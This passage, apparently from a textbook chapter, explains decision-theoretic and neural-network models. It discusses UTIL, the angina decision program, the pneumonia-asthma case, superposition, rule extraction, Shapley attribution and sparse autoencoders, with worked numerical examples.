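Klein (1987), in *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, proposed a program called UTIL to explain such models. His main example concerns a computer operator whose print queue is almost full. A huge file is waiting for a printer that is out of order, and if the queue fills up, the system will crash. The operator could print the file at once on a fast printer that uses expensive paper, or send it back to the user's own disk, among other options. With invented scores out of 100, and the weights in brackets, the comparison might look like this:

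| | User's waiting time (0.5) | Operator's work (0.3) | Cost of paper (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print it now | 90 | 90 | 20 | 76 |
| Send it back | 30 | 70 | 100 | 56 |
| Weighted difference | +30 | +6 | −16 | +20 |

In an additive model, the weights and scores are the reasons for the ranking. Klein contrasts this with programs that try their options in a fixed order, where only the programmer knows the reason for the order. The order of MYCIN's rules had the same fault.

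An additive model can still be hard to understand, because a user can take in the contributions of three objectives at a glance but not those of thirty. In a talk on these models, Ouerdane (2026) described them as transparent because the weights are explicit and each objective's contribution is traceable. She nevertheless proposed that each explanation should rest on well-understood properties of the model and use statements that the recipient can easily grasp.

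Klein's answer became known as interpretive value analysis, and Klein and Shortliffe (1995) developed it further in *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice*. The method rates how compelling each objective is, meaning how much it contributes to the comparison, and picks out those that are far more compelling than the rest. In the operator's decision, waiting time is the most compelling reason to print now, and the cost of paper is the main reason against. A short explanation could be that printing now uses expensive paper but gets the output to the user much sooner. It can leave out the operator's work because the 30 points for waiting time already outweigh the 16 for paper.

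Erwig and Kumar (2022) likewise explain why one option beat another by merging, filtering and aggregating the detailed values behind the totals. Merging matters when no single advantage is decisive. For example, an option with ten advantages worth 2 points each and one disadvantage worth 15 wins by 5 points, but only the disadvantage stands out. A program that reported only the disadvantage would give the user a reason to choose the other option. To explain the result, the program has to group the small advantages and present them together.

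*A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model* criticises earlier methods for having no formal justification for the arguments they select. Its own method uses several kinds of reasoning for different cases. If one option is better on every objective, for instance, the program need not mention the weights.

UTIL was also meant to let users change the model when they found an explanation unconvincing. If the operator thinks paper deserves more weight, the program could show him that its weight would have to rise from 0.2 to more than 0.36 for sending the file back to become the better choice, assuming the other two weights keep their ratio. He might then realise he doesn't care about paper that much, or he might keep adjusting the weights until the program recommends what he wanted, in which case its advice could no longer correct his intuition. Klein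 did not think a model's choices had to match its users' own, but he expected users to believe the model only if its choices were justified convincingly.

His 1987 proposal illustrates this with hypothetical dialogues. He later built demonstration programs for marketing, process control and medicine. These programs are good evidence that the method can be used in different fields, but they do not measure whether users understand the result.

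Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument*, tested arguments on users. Their program, the Generator of Evaluative Arguments, uses an additive model of the individual user's values to choose, order and phrase its arguments. The experiment examined whether tailoring and conciseness made the arguments more effective. In a later article, Carenini and Moore report that it confirmed the effect of conciseness but only marginally confirmed the effect of tailoring, although other researchers had since found further support for tailoring. The result for conciseness supports the decision to leave out minor objectives. But a user can find a short argument convincing without understanding the model or knowing what would have changed the recommendation.

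### Comparing a patient with the typical patient

A doctor who treats chest pain every week needs to know why a particular patient should have something other than the usual treatment, or why the usual treatment is still right, but doesn't need a full account of every decision. *A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models* (Jimison, 2013) describes a program that works on this principle. Jimison designed it at Stanford in the 1980s for cardiologists to use with patients who had suspected angina (chest pain caused by a lack of blood flow to the heart).

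The program starts with a generic influence diagram for all such patients. Each probability and utility has a distribution, a range of possible values with some more likely than others, rather than a single number. The means describe the typical patient, and the treatment with the highest mean expected utility is the usual one. Answers to questions then narrow the distributions. For example, the patient's age, sex and other diseases narrow the range for the risk of dying in surgery, and how active he is narrows the range for how bad living with angina would be.

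The program explains a variable if the patient's value is unusual or if a small difference from the typical patient changes the choice of treatment. If the patient is extremely old, for example, the program mentions his age and the factors that depend on it, such as surgical risk. In the treat-or-wait example, the typical patient has a 10% chance of the disease and this one has an 8% chance, which changes the best action from treating to waiting, but a program that looked only for unusual values would not mention the difference.

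Jimison uses the same idea in the display. The variables with the most influence on the decision have the largest nodes, and the program can hide variables that would not change the decision. It orders its questions by weighing the expected value of information against the time and difficulty of answering, and suggests stopping when another question would not be worth the effort.

The display also compares the expected utilities of the treatments, such as medication and bypass surgery. The program draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the expected utility of each treatment, and repeats this many times. It then shows the mean for each treatment with error bars, and Jimison suggests using their overlap to judge how secure the choice is. The overlap can mislead when the same factors affect both treatments equally. If these factors made both utilities vary between 60 and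 90, but surgery was better by 2 points in every draw, the bars would overlap almost completely even though surgery was always the better choice. Displaying the difference between the treatments would avoid this problem.

An explanation that compares the patient with a typical one can be short because it relies on the doctor understanding and accepting the generic model. The doctor can ask for a summary of that model, but if it is wrong about the risk of surgery for every patient, explaining how this patient differs from the average will not reveal the mistake. This kind of explanation suits a cardiologist better than a patient, who may not know what is typical.

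The patient's own values enter the model only indirectly. To spare him questions about hypothetical gambles, Jimison's program can ask how many blocks he walks in a day and estimate from the answer how much angina would trouble him. This question is much easier to answer, but a man may hardly walk because of the pain and badly want to walk again. Jimison acknowledges that, with a few exceptions, nobody had collected the population data needed to estimate utilities this way, so an expert had to supply the distributions. Her paper describes the design and reports no trial with doctors or patients. Until someone asks the patient directly, a doctor should treat an explanation that he "does not mind occasional angina" as a guess based on people like him.

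## Why is a neural network usually harder to explain than a belief network?

The explanations so far have all depended on names. QIQ could tell Harry about the dog because someone had labelled a node "dog", and the advice to treat or wait made sense because the doctor already knew what "disease present" meant. In a neural network, people label the inputs and outputs but not the hidden units between them. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, observes that a trace of rules may or may not be informative, but the weights of a multi-layer network are unlikely to be.

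### Comparing the parts

| | Belief network built with experts | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What does a node stand for? | A named variable, such as bronchitis | A named input or output, or a hidden unit with no agreed meaning |
| What do the numbers mean? | Probabilities, such as an 80% chance of breathlessness with bronchitis | How strongly one unit's output affects the next unit's total |
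| Can an expert check one part? | Yes, against experience or patient records | Rarely, apart from the overall effect of an input on the output |
| What does changing one number do? | Corrects one claim and leaves the others as they were | May change the effects of several inputs at once |

A lung specialist can dispute the 80% without seeing the rest of the belief network, but she can't do the same for the weight between an input and a hidden unit, because its effect depends on the bias, the weights leading out of the unit and how the data is coded. If smoking were coded as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, a weight of 0.08 would have the same effect as 0.8 does now.

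A small network shows why hidden units need not match any concept. It has two inputs, x₁ for "smoker" and x₂ for "short of breath", each coded 0 or 1. Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, feed a risk score y. Here are two versions:

- Network A: h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, and y = 3h₁ + h₂
- Network B: h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y = 2h₁ + h₂

In network B, y = 2(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂, so both networks give every patient the same score. The hidden units of network A are easy to name. In network B, h₂ is 1 for a smoker who breathes normally, −1 for a breathless non-smoker, and 0 for a patient with both characteristics or neither. Doctors have no word for this quantity, and training that only compares the scores with the right answers gives no reason to prefer network A. Infinitely many other networks give the same scores, because the next layer can undo any mixture from which the two inputs can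 be recovered.

Suppose the doctor thinks breathlessness should count for twice as much. In network A she can raise the weight on h₂ from 1 to 2, which gives 3x₁ + 2x₂. The same change in network B gives 4x₁, so smoking counts for more and breathlessness no longer counts at all.

These units are linear, but practical networks use nonlinear ones, which restrict the mixing. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. With ReLU, h₂ in network B would be 0 instead of −1 for a breathless non-smoker, and the score would be 2 instead of 1. But adding a bias of 1 to h₂ keeps its total from going below zero, and the output can then subtract that 1. Network B again matches network A for every patient, and its hidden units are as hard to name as before.

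A belief network could also have strange variables like these, but it usually doesn't, because its builders decide what each node means before they fill in the probabilities.

### More features than units

In network B, smoking adds 1 to both hidden units, while breathlessness adds 1 to one and subtracts 1 from the other. This is a small example of distributed representation, in which a pattern across several units represents each concept, and each unit helps represent several concepts. With two units, a little algebra is enough to separate the two concepts.

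Separating them is harder if the network represents more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents. As an illustration, two units can represent three rare lung conditions:

| Condition | Effect on unit 1 | Effect on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a condition, the next layer multiplies the two units' outputs by the numbers in that condition's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A patient with only condition A gets the correct readings, 1 for A and 0 for B and C. A patient with A and B gets 0.5 for each instead of 1. A patient with all three looks healthy because the effects cancel. But if each condition affects one patient in a hundred, independently of the others, only about three patients in 10,000 have more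 than one, so the network saves a unit and makes few errors.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks that developed arrangements of this kind, including triangles like this one. They thought it very unclear how far the result would apply to real networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how such a network packs in more features as each one becomes rarer, and how features interfere substantially with each other when many share the same units.

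The evidence from large networks is less direct. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states that most units in modern transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, respond to mixtures of concepts, though units with a single meaning can exist in the same layer. It attributes the mixtures to superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) rightly calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because units can respond to several things for other reasons. In Network B, for example, both units are mixed even though there are no more features than units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that the directions a network learns for features need not line up with individual units.

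Either cause prevents a doctor from reading a unit as a node in a belief network. If the cause is superposition, rare features are the most likely to share units, so she might find a clear unit for old age but none for an unusual and dangerous combination of findings. Researchers can recover some features with the methods in the next section, but they have to work out what each one represents after training.

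### The pneumonia study

In the 1990s, a project in Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. The team built the models from 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died.

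The models differed greatly in size:

| Model | Patient variables used | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with eight hidden units | 46 | About 600 weights |
| Learned rules (average of six sets) | 41 | 204 rules with 475 conditions |
| Learned belief network | 6 | 111 probabilities |
| Logistic regression on variables chosen by a belief-network algorithm | 9 | 10 numbers |

The models differed much less in accuracy. Cooper and his co-authors used each model to select a given share of the patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those had died. At a share of about 30%, fewer than 1.5% of the selected patients had died, for every model. At every share between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

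*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a larger advantage for neural networks. Caruana had worked on the original project. The paper compares models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

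The neural networks were strong candidates for the project's planned clinical trial. But a program that learned rules from one of the datasets had produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and his colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

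Some invented numbers show how a true pattern can give deadly advice. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care, but 25% would die at home. Of the other patients, 11% die in hospital. A model trained on hospital records learns

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

and correctly ranks asthmatic patients as low-risk. A doctor deciding whether to send one of them home needs

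P(death | asthma, treated at home) = 25%

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the first kind of figure a risk "under current care". They warn that a patient's risk may be low precisely because current care is adequate, so withholding the care could do harm.

Testing the models on new cases could not reveal this mistake, because the patients in the test set had received the same usual care. A model that gave asthmatic patients a 25% risk would have looked less accurate. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, pointed out the underlying problem. The database contained only hospital patients, so their rules depended on the assumption that people who did well in hospital would do equally well at home. Cooper and his co-authors stated the same assumption and added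 that it would be unethical to test it by assigning patients to home or hospital at random.

The asthma rule was easy to delete once someone had noticed it. Logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the neural network too, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected it in favor of logistic regression because they could not tell what else in the network needed fixing. For example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment.

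A doctor could have checked the neural network for the asthma problem by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. This test works for any pattern she thinks of. But 46 variables form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and a dangerous pattern may appear only in a particular combination. By reading a list of rules, she can find a mistake she wasn't looking for.

Parts of the story are poorly supported. Neither Cooper's article nor Ambrosino's mentions the asthma rule, and Caruana and colleagues give no admission figures to support the intensive-care explanation. They also infer, without reporting a test, that the neural networks must have learned the pattern. But the pattern itself is real, as they found it again in the 14,199 patients with a new additive model, which shows each variable's effect as a graph that experts can edit. The same model associated chronic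 lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and they suspected that earlier or more intensive care explained this too.

Nobody on the original project had recognised those two patterns, so it was reasonable to worry about other hidden problems. But using readable models had not been enough to find the two patterns, since someone still had to look at the right part of the model and doubt it. In this case, readability did not require a loss of accuracy. The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression.

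A belief network learned from the same records could have made the same mistake. One built with doctors might have included a node for intensive care, with an arrow from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to survival. If the builders had left out that node, a doctor could have noticed that it was missing from the diagram. She would still have needed figures from elsewhere for asthmatic patients treated at home, because the hospital records contained none.

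People can easily misinterpret a number even when it is easy to read. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of deaths from covid-19, based on the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, in which current smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. The researchers who built the model warned against treating this as cause and effect, but policymakers at first did so, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. A likely reason for the result is that the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so the figure for smoking left out part of the harm.

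### Are neural networks closer to human thinking?

Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, could object that this comparison rests on a mistaken view of how experts reason. If experts do not use rules or explicit probabilities, a neural network may resemble them more than MYCIN or a belief network does.

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) extend their earlier argument that experts do not follow rules. They think experience changes the connections in an expert's brain in ways that nobody can describe as rules or concepts. A neural network also improves by adjusting its connections, without a theory of the field.

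If they are right, a network that closely imitated an expert would be as hard to explain as her intuition. Their argument therefore weakens the claim that systems modelled on experts are easier to explain, but it gives no reason to think that neural networks are easy to explain.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus also doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Two networks that start from different weights can agree on every training case and then disagree completely about new ones, whereas experts who learned from different cases still tend to agree. They retell a legend about an army network trained to recognise tanks hidden among trees. It failed on new photographs because all the training pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day, and it had learned to detect shadows. The legend is not evidence, but the pneumonia study shows the same danger with real patients.

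More recently, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared the properties that people and an image-recognition network rely on when they judge which objects are similar. Some of the network's properties seemed easy to interpret, but the network relied much more on what objects look like, while people relied more on what the objects are. A network can therefore group many objects as a person would, but for different reasons.

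Artificial and biological neurons resemble each other more closely as single units. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) notes in passing that biological neurons also respond to mixtures of features. This is little help to someone who wants an explanation, because a doctor justifies a diagnosis by talking about the X-ray and the patient's history, not her neurons, whereas the pneumonia network could only output a number.

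### When a belief network loses its advantage

The comparison has favoured belief networks whose builders chose the variables and the arrows. Cooper and his co-authors learned theirs from data, which makes the diagram harder to trust. One of their algorithms produces a set of graphs that are equally consistent with the data, some with arrows pointing in opposite directions. They explain that these graphs are equivalent for predicting deaths, but not for predicting the effects of treatments. A doctor who reads a learned arrow as a cause could be wrong even if the network predicts deaths well.

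The algorithm also found signs of hidden variables, which influence the recorded ones but do not appear in the data. The team could not turn those results into a usable belief network, so they used the algorithm only to choose variables for logistic regression.

Keeping a hidden variable would have created a problem much like that of a hidden unit. Suppose an unnamed yes-or-no variable H affects two yes-or-no findings. The network needs five probabilities, one for H and one for each finding with and without H. Patient records can determine only three numbers, because the two findings have four combinations whose probabilities must add up to 1. Many sets of five probabilities therefore fit the records equally well. If one set includes a 70% chance of fever when H is present, a doctor cannot say whether 70% is right, because she does not know what H represents.

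A model's size also affects how hard it is to explain. The smallest model in the pneumonia study was a logistic regression with nine variables, which uses the same formula as a single neural unit with a logistic output. It has no hidden units, so each weight has a definite meaning, which is the amount that a one-unit increase in an input adds to the log odds if the other inputs stay the same. The model has only ten numbers, and Cooper and his co-authors made a preliminary version that doctors could use on paper. The learned belief network had 111 probabilities, and Šutovský's outbreak networks had a separate subnetwork for every patient.

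Even so, a diagram of six named variables makes it easy to spot when an important one is missing. The learned belief network left out the patient's age, so it could not pick out any group of likely survivors smaller than 36% of the patients. A doctor who knew how much more dangerous pneumonia is for old people could have noticed the omission without any calculation.

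## How far can a neural network's computation be restated as rules or concepts?

If a list of rules gave the same answers as a neural network, a doctor could read it and find mistakes she can't see in the weights, like the one about asthma. Researchers began extracting rules from neural networks in the 1980s, when the networks were starting to compete with expert systems.

### A rule for one case

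*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes MACIE, an expert system whose stored knowledge is a neural network. MACIE asks the user questions, reaches a conclusion and justifies it with an if-then rule, although it stores no rules.

A small network from the paper shows how this is possible. It chooses between three conclusions, G1, G2 and G3, by adding up weighted inputs and taking the highest total. An input counts as +1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 while it is unknown. Here the user has entered only that V2 is true:

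| Conclusion | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 is 7 points ahead of G2. Learning V1 and learning V3 could each narrow the gap by at most 1, so the program can rule out G2 immediately. It next asks about V3, which counts strongly for G1 and against G3. If V3 is true, G1 leads G3 by 6 to 0. V1 could change that lead by only 1, so the program concludes G1 without asking about V1.

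The program could justify this with the rule "if V2 and V3 are true, then G1". The rule has perfect fidelity, since the network would choose G1 whatever V1 turned out to be. But V2 is unnecessary, because when V3 is true the network would choose G1 even if V2 were false. A user who read the rule might think V2 had mattered. The program can avoid this by dropping each condition in turn and checking whether the conclusion still holds. This gives the kind of sufficient set that Koopman and Renooij look for in belief networks.

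A correct rule can still leave out the reasons for it. Gallant's main example is a network that diagnoses faults in an imaginary lemonade factory from eight unreliable gauges. It was right in about 81% of simulated cases, compared with 51% for always choosing the most common answer. The network diagnoses a hydrogen problem even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, as long as the other readings fit. This might seem absurd to an operator who doesn't know that the two gauges are wrong 15% and 25% of the time, and that Gallant made a hydrogen problem count 20 times as much in training as normal operation. Neither fact would appear in an if-then rule, just as MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children left out the reason, which is that the drug can stain their teeth.

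This kind of reasoning is easy for the lemonade network because it has no hidden units. A rule for one case doesn't show how the network will handle the next one, so a doctor looking for unknown mistakes would need rules for the whole network.

### Rules for the whole network

An obvious way to get rules from a network is to take each unit in turn, search for every combination of inputs that is enough to switch it on, and write each combination as a rule. Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights of 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, a fourth with a weight of 0.4, and a bias of −9. If any two of the first three inputs are on, the total is at least 6.0 + 6.1 − 9 = 3.1, which gives a logistic output of about 0.96. If only one of them is on, the total is at most 6.2 + 0.4 − 9 = −2.4, which gives an output of about 0.08. The unit therefore switches on when at least two of the first three inputs are on, and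 the search produces three rules, one for each pair.

Three rules are easy to read. But if a unit needs any five of ten inputs, the search produces

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

separate rules with five conditions each, and a reader could easily miss that they all express one idea. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, therefore proposed a method that writes "5 of these 10" as a single rule. Their M-of-N method has six steps:

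1. Group the links into each unit that have similar weights.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average, here 6.1.
3. Remove groups that never affect whether the unit switches on, such as the link with weight 0.4.
4. Retrain the biases, keeping the weights fixed, to repair any damage from the first three steps.
5. Write each unit as a rule with a threshold, such as "6.1 × (number of inputs that are on) is more than 9".
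6. Simplify the rule where possible, here to "2 of these 3".

The method assumes that each unit is almost fully on or off, and it requires names for the hidden units. Towell and Shavlik get these names by building the network from experts' existing rules, with one hidden unit for each intermediate concept, and then training it to correct the rules. They assume that training does not change what a unit means. The same method would produce conditions such as "hidden unit 5 is on" for a network that was not built from rules, like the one in the pneumonia study.

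They tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, where the cell cuts out superfluous DNA. They compared the method with SUBSET, their own version of the search for combinations.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSET rules: agreement with the network | 87% | 86% |
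| M-of-N rules: agreement with the network | 99% | 93% |
| M-of-N rules: agreement when the network was wrong | 10% | 31% |
| Number of SUBSET rules | 322 | 364 |

These figures come from the training examples. On new examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks. For promoters, the method reduced a network of 3,000 links to nine rules. Towell and Shavlik also tested the method on artificial problems with known answers. One defined a class as everything with exactly two of six properties, which takes 15 ordinary rules to express. Whenever the M-of-N method learned this class, it extracted the correct rule.

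The third row of the table shows that the rules seldom made the same errors as the network, probably because they left out weak links that had picked up accidental patterns. This can make the rules better at the task than the network, but it makes them less useful to a developer looking for the network's mistakes, because they describe a simpler system than the one she has. The percentages may rest on few cases, since a trained network makes few errors on its own training examples.

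How readable the rules are depends on the reader. One of the nine rules counts the matches with three DNA patterns, multiplies the counts by 3.8, 3.0 and −3.0, and requires a total above 10. Towell and Shavlik call such rules "somewhat murky", though biologists already used a similar format, called a weight matrix. A biologist could also learn something from the absence of conditions about the twist of the DNA molecule, which were in the experts' original rules but which the trained network ignored. But Towell and Shavlik judged readability by counting rules and conditions and by inspecting the rules, without giving them to other readers.

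### A tree that imitates the network

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that doesn't need named hidden units because it treats the network as a black box. It builds a decision tree that imitates the network's outputs. In this kind of tree, each branching point is a question about the patient and each path ends in a prediction, with no choices or utilities.

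TREPAN first has the network classify all its training cases. It then looks for the question that best separates the cases according to the network's answers. A question can have the M-of-N form, such as whether a patient has at least two of three symptoms. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of cases after a few questions, because each question splits the cases into smaller groups. TREPAN makes up more cases that fit the branch and gets the network's answers for those too, so it has at least 1,000 cases for each question. It always extends the branch with the highest value of

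(share of cases that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

and in the experiments it stopped at 15 questions. The next table shows its results on new cases. C4.5 is a program that learns a tree directly from the data, without a network.

| | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
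| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

A doctor could follow the heart disease tree, which had about 12 questions and was much more accurate than the tree learned directly from patient data. Craven and Shavlik, too, judged how understandable the trees were only by their size.

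The promoter results show why accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity. The tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network, yet the two disagreed on 14.3% of the 468 sequences, or about 67. Since each sequence either is a promoter or is not, exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. The network was right in about 40 of these cases and the tree in the rest.

A tree can have high fidelity and still omit the pattern that matters most. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and asthma changes the network's answer for half of them. A tree that never mentions asthma could still agree with the network on 97.5% of patients. TREPAN's formula would also give an asthma branch low priority, because few patients reach it. The tree would look sensible to a doctor even though the network was still recommending that asthmatic patients stay at home.

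TREPAN's made-up cases can also be unrealistic because it draws each characteristic separately, according to how common it is. Within a branch, it may combine pregnancy with an age of 80. The tree could then use up questions on how the network treats patients who don't exist.

A decision tree is a reconstructive explanation, since the network does not apply the tree's tests to reach its answer. A program that shows a tree to a doctor could at least check whether the tree and the network give the same answer for her patient, and withhold the explanation if they do not. Even when the answers match, they may be based on different evidence. If most patients have both a cough and an abnormal X-ray or neither, the tree might use the cough and the network the X-ray.

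### Dividing the result among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the network's result for one patient, rather than imitating the network. A common method calculates the shares with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work among its contributors.

Suppose a network predicts the risk of lung cancer from two facts, with these invented results:

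| What the network has to go on | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The patient smokes | 20% |
| The X-ray is abnormal | 40% |
| Both | 70% |

Smoking adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the X-ray. The X-ray adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

smoking: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points

X-ray: (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 points

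The shares add up to 60 points, which is the rise from 10% to 70%.

Averaging over all six orders deals with the problem in Harry's balance sheet, where the weight of each finding depended on when he entered it. The sneezing gets an average weight of +0.98, the paw marks −0.12 and the barking +0.12, which add up to his total of +0.97 apart from rounding. Harry would now see that the barking counts in favour of a cold, but not that it does so by way of the paw marks and the cat.

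Shapley values measure how much each input moved a particular result away from a starting point. They don't predict the effect of changing an input. If the X-ray is abnormal, removing the information that the patient smokes lowers the risk from 70% to 40%, a drop of 30 points, although smoking's Shapley value is 20 points. They also don't show how the network combined the inputs. Networks A and B from the last section give every patient the same score, so their inputs get the same Shapley values even though their hidden units work differently.

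Shapley values also depend on how the program fills in missing inputs, because a network requires a number for every input. Suppose the risk score is 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for everyone else. Half the patients are over 65, and all of them, but no one else, receive a pension. An older patient's score is then 0.5 above average. If the program fills in a missing age at random from all patients, age gets the whole 0.5 and the pension gets nothing. If it fills in the age from patients with the same pension status, age and pension get 0.25 each, though the network ignores pensions. Both calculations follow Shapley's rule. A researcher who wants to know what the network uses should prefer the first, but a doctor who sees only the bars on a screen cannot tell which one the program used.

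Computing the values exactly can also be impractical. The pneumonia network's 46 inputs form about 70 trillion subsets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

Of all these methods, attribution gives a busy doctor the most direct answer, at least when the inputs have medical names. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, it could show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Most doctors would find that alarming, and they would have to work out for themselves that the lower risk was due to intensive care. If the input is an X-ray image, attribution divides the result among thousands of pixels. This may show the doctor where to look, but not what the network detected there.

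### Turning activity into features

To find out what a network detects, researchers have to look at its hidden units, which often respond to mixtures of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the mixtures. It rewrites the activity of many units as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here x is the list of the units' outputs, and each d is a direction (a fixed pattern across all the units). Each z is the strength of one feature and is zero most of the time, and b is a constant pattern. In the earlier example, where two units represented three lung conditions, a patient with only condition B produces the outputs −0.5 and 0.87. A sparse autoencoder that had learned the three directions would rewrite these outputs as 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

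Nobody gives the autoencoder the directions. Researchers train it on records of the units' activity, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

squared difference between x and its reconstruction + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned the 2,304 numbers at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, into 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

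After training, the features have numbers but no names. To label one, a person reads the passages in which it is most active and looks for something they share, such as legal terminology. With tens of thousands of features, researchers often have a language model do this. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a common check in which a second language model uses the label to predict whether the feature will be active on further examples. A label that passes this check can still mislead a user, because it describes when the feature is active, not how the feature affects the network's answer.

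### Do the features belong to the network?

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data with known features. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and made some features much more common than others, as in real models. Then they trained four leading designs of sparse autoencoder on the data. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%.

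Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. This is discouraging for a doctor, since a network's dangerous mistakes may well involve rare conditions. But when all the features were equally common, the fourth design, which allows only a fixed number of active features, recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered just three of 3,200.

Korznikov and his co-authors compared autoencoders trained on real language models with partly random versions. In some versions they fixed either the directions or the patterns of activity at random values, and in another they kept every direction close to its random starting point. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has found real features, the partly random versions should do far worse.

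| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the activity does it reproduce? | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Do labels predict when features are active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Do a few features identify a known concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Does editing features change only the intended fact? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second row matters most for explanation, because a sensible label is only weak evidence that a feature is real if partly random features can be labelled almost as well. These results do not prove that trained features are meaningless, since a direction in the mildest random version could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves some room for learning. But a score of 0.90 for labels does not show that the network uses the labelled concepts.

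Chanin found that two tests in SAEBench, the standard collection of autoencoder tests, gave lower scores at some settings the longer an autoencoder had trained. In a comparison of four similar autoencoders, only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell them apart. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and Korznikov and colleagues found that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction while missing most of the true features. Chanin's most reliable test uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five, so better tests seem possible.

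Developers can tolerate this uncertainty if they treat a feature as a lead to investigate. A doctor who sees a feature labeled "tuberculosis" would probably trust the label the way she trusts the name of a node in a belief network. But training produced the feature, and the label is a guess about what it represents, often made by another language model.

### Tracing how features affect each other

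A list of active features leaves out the steps between them, which researchers trace with transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the network's activity at one point, while a transcoder uses sparse features to reproduce the output that a block of units computes from its input.

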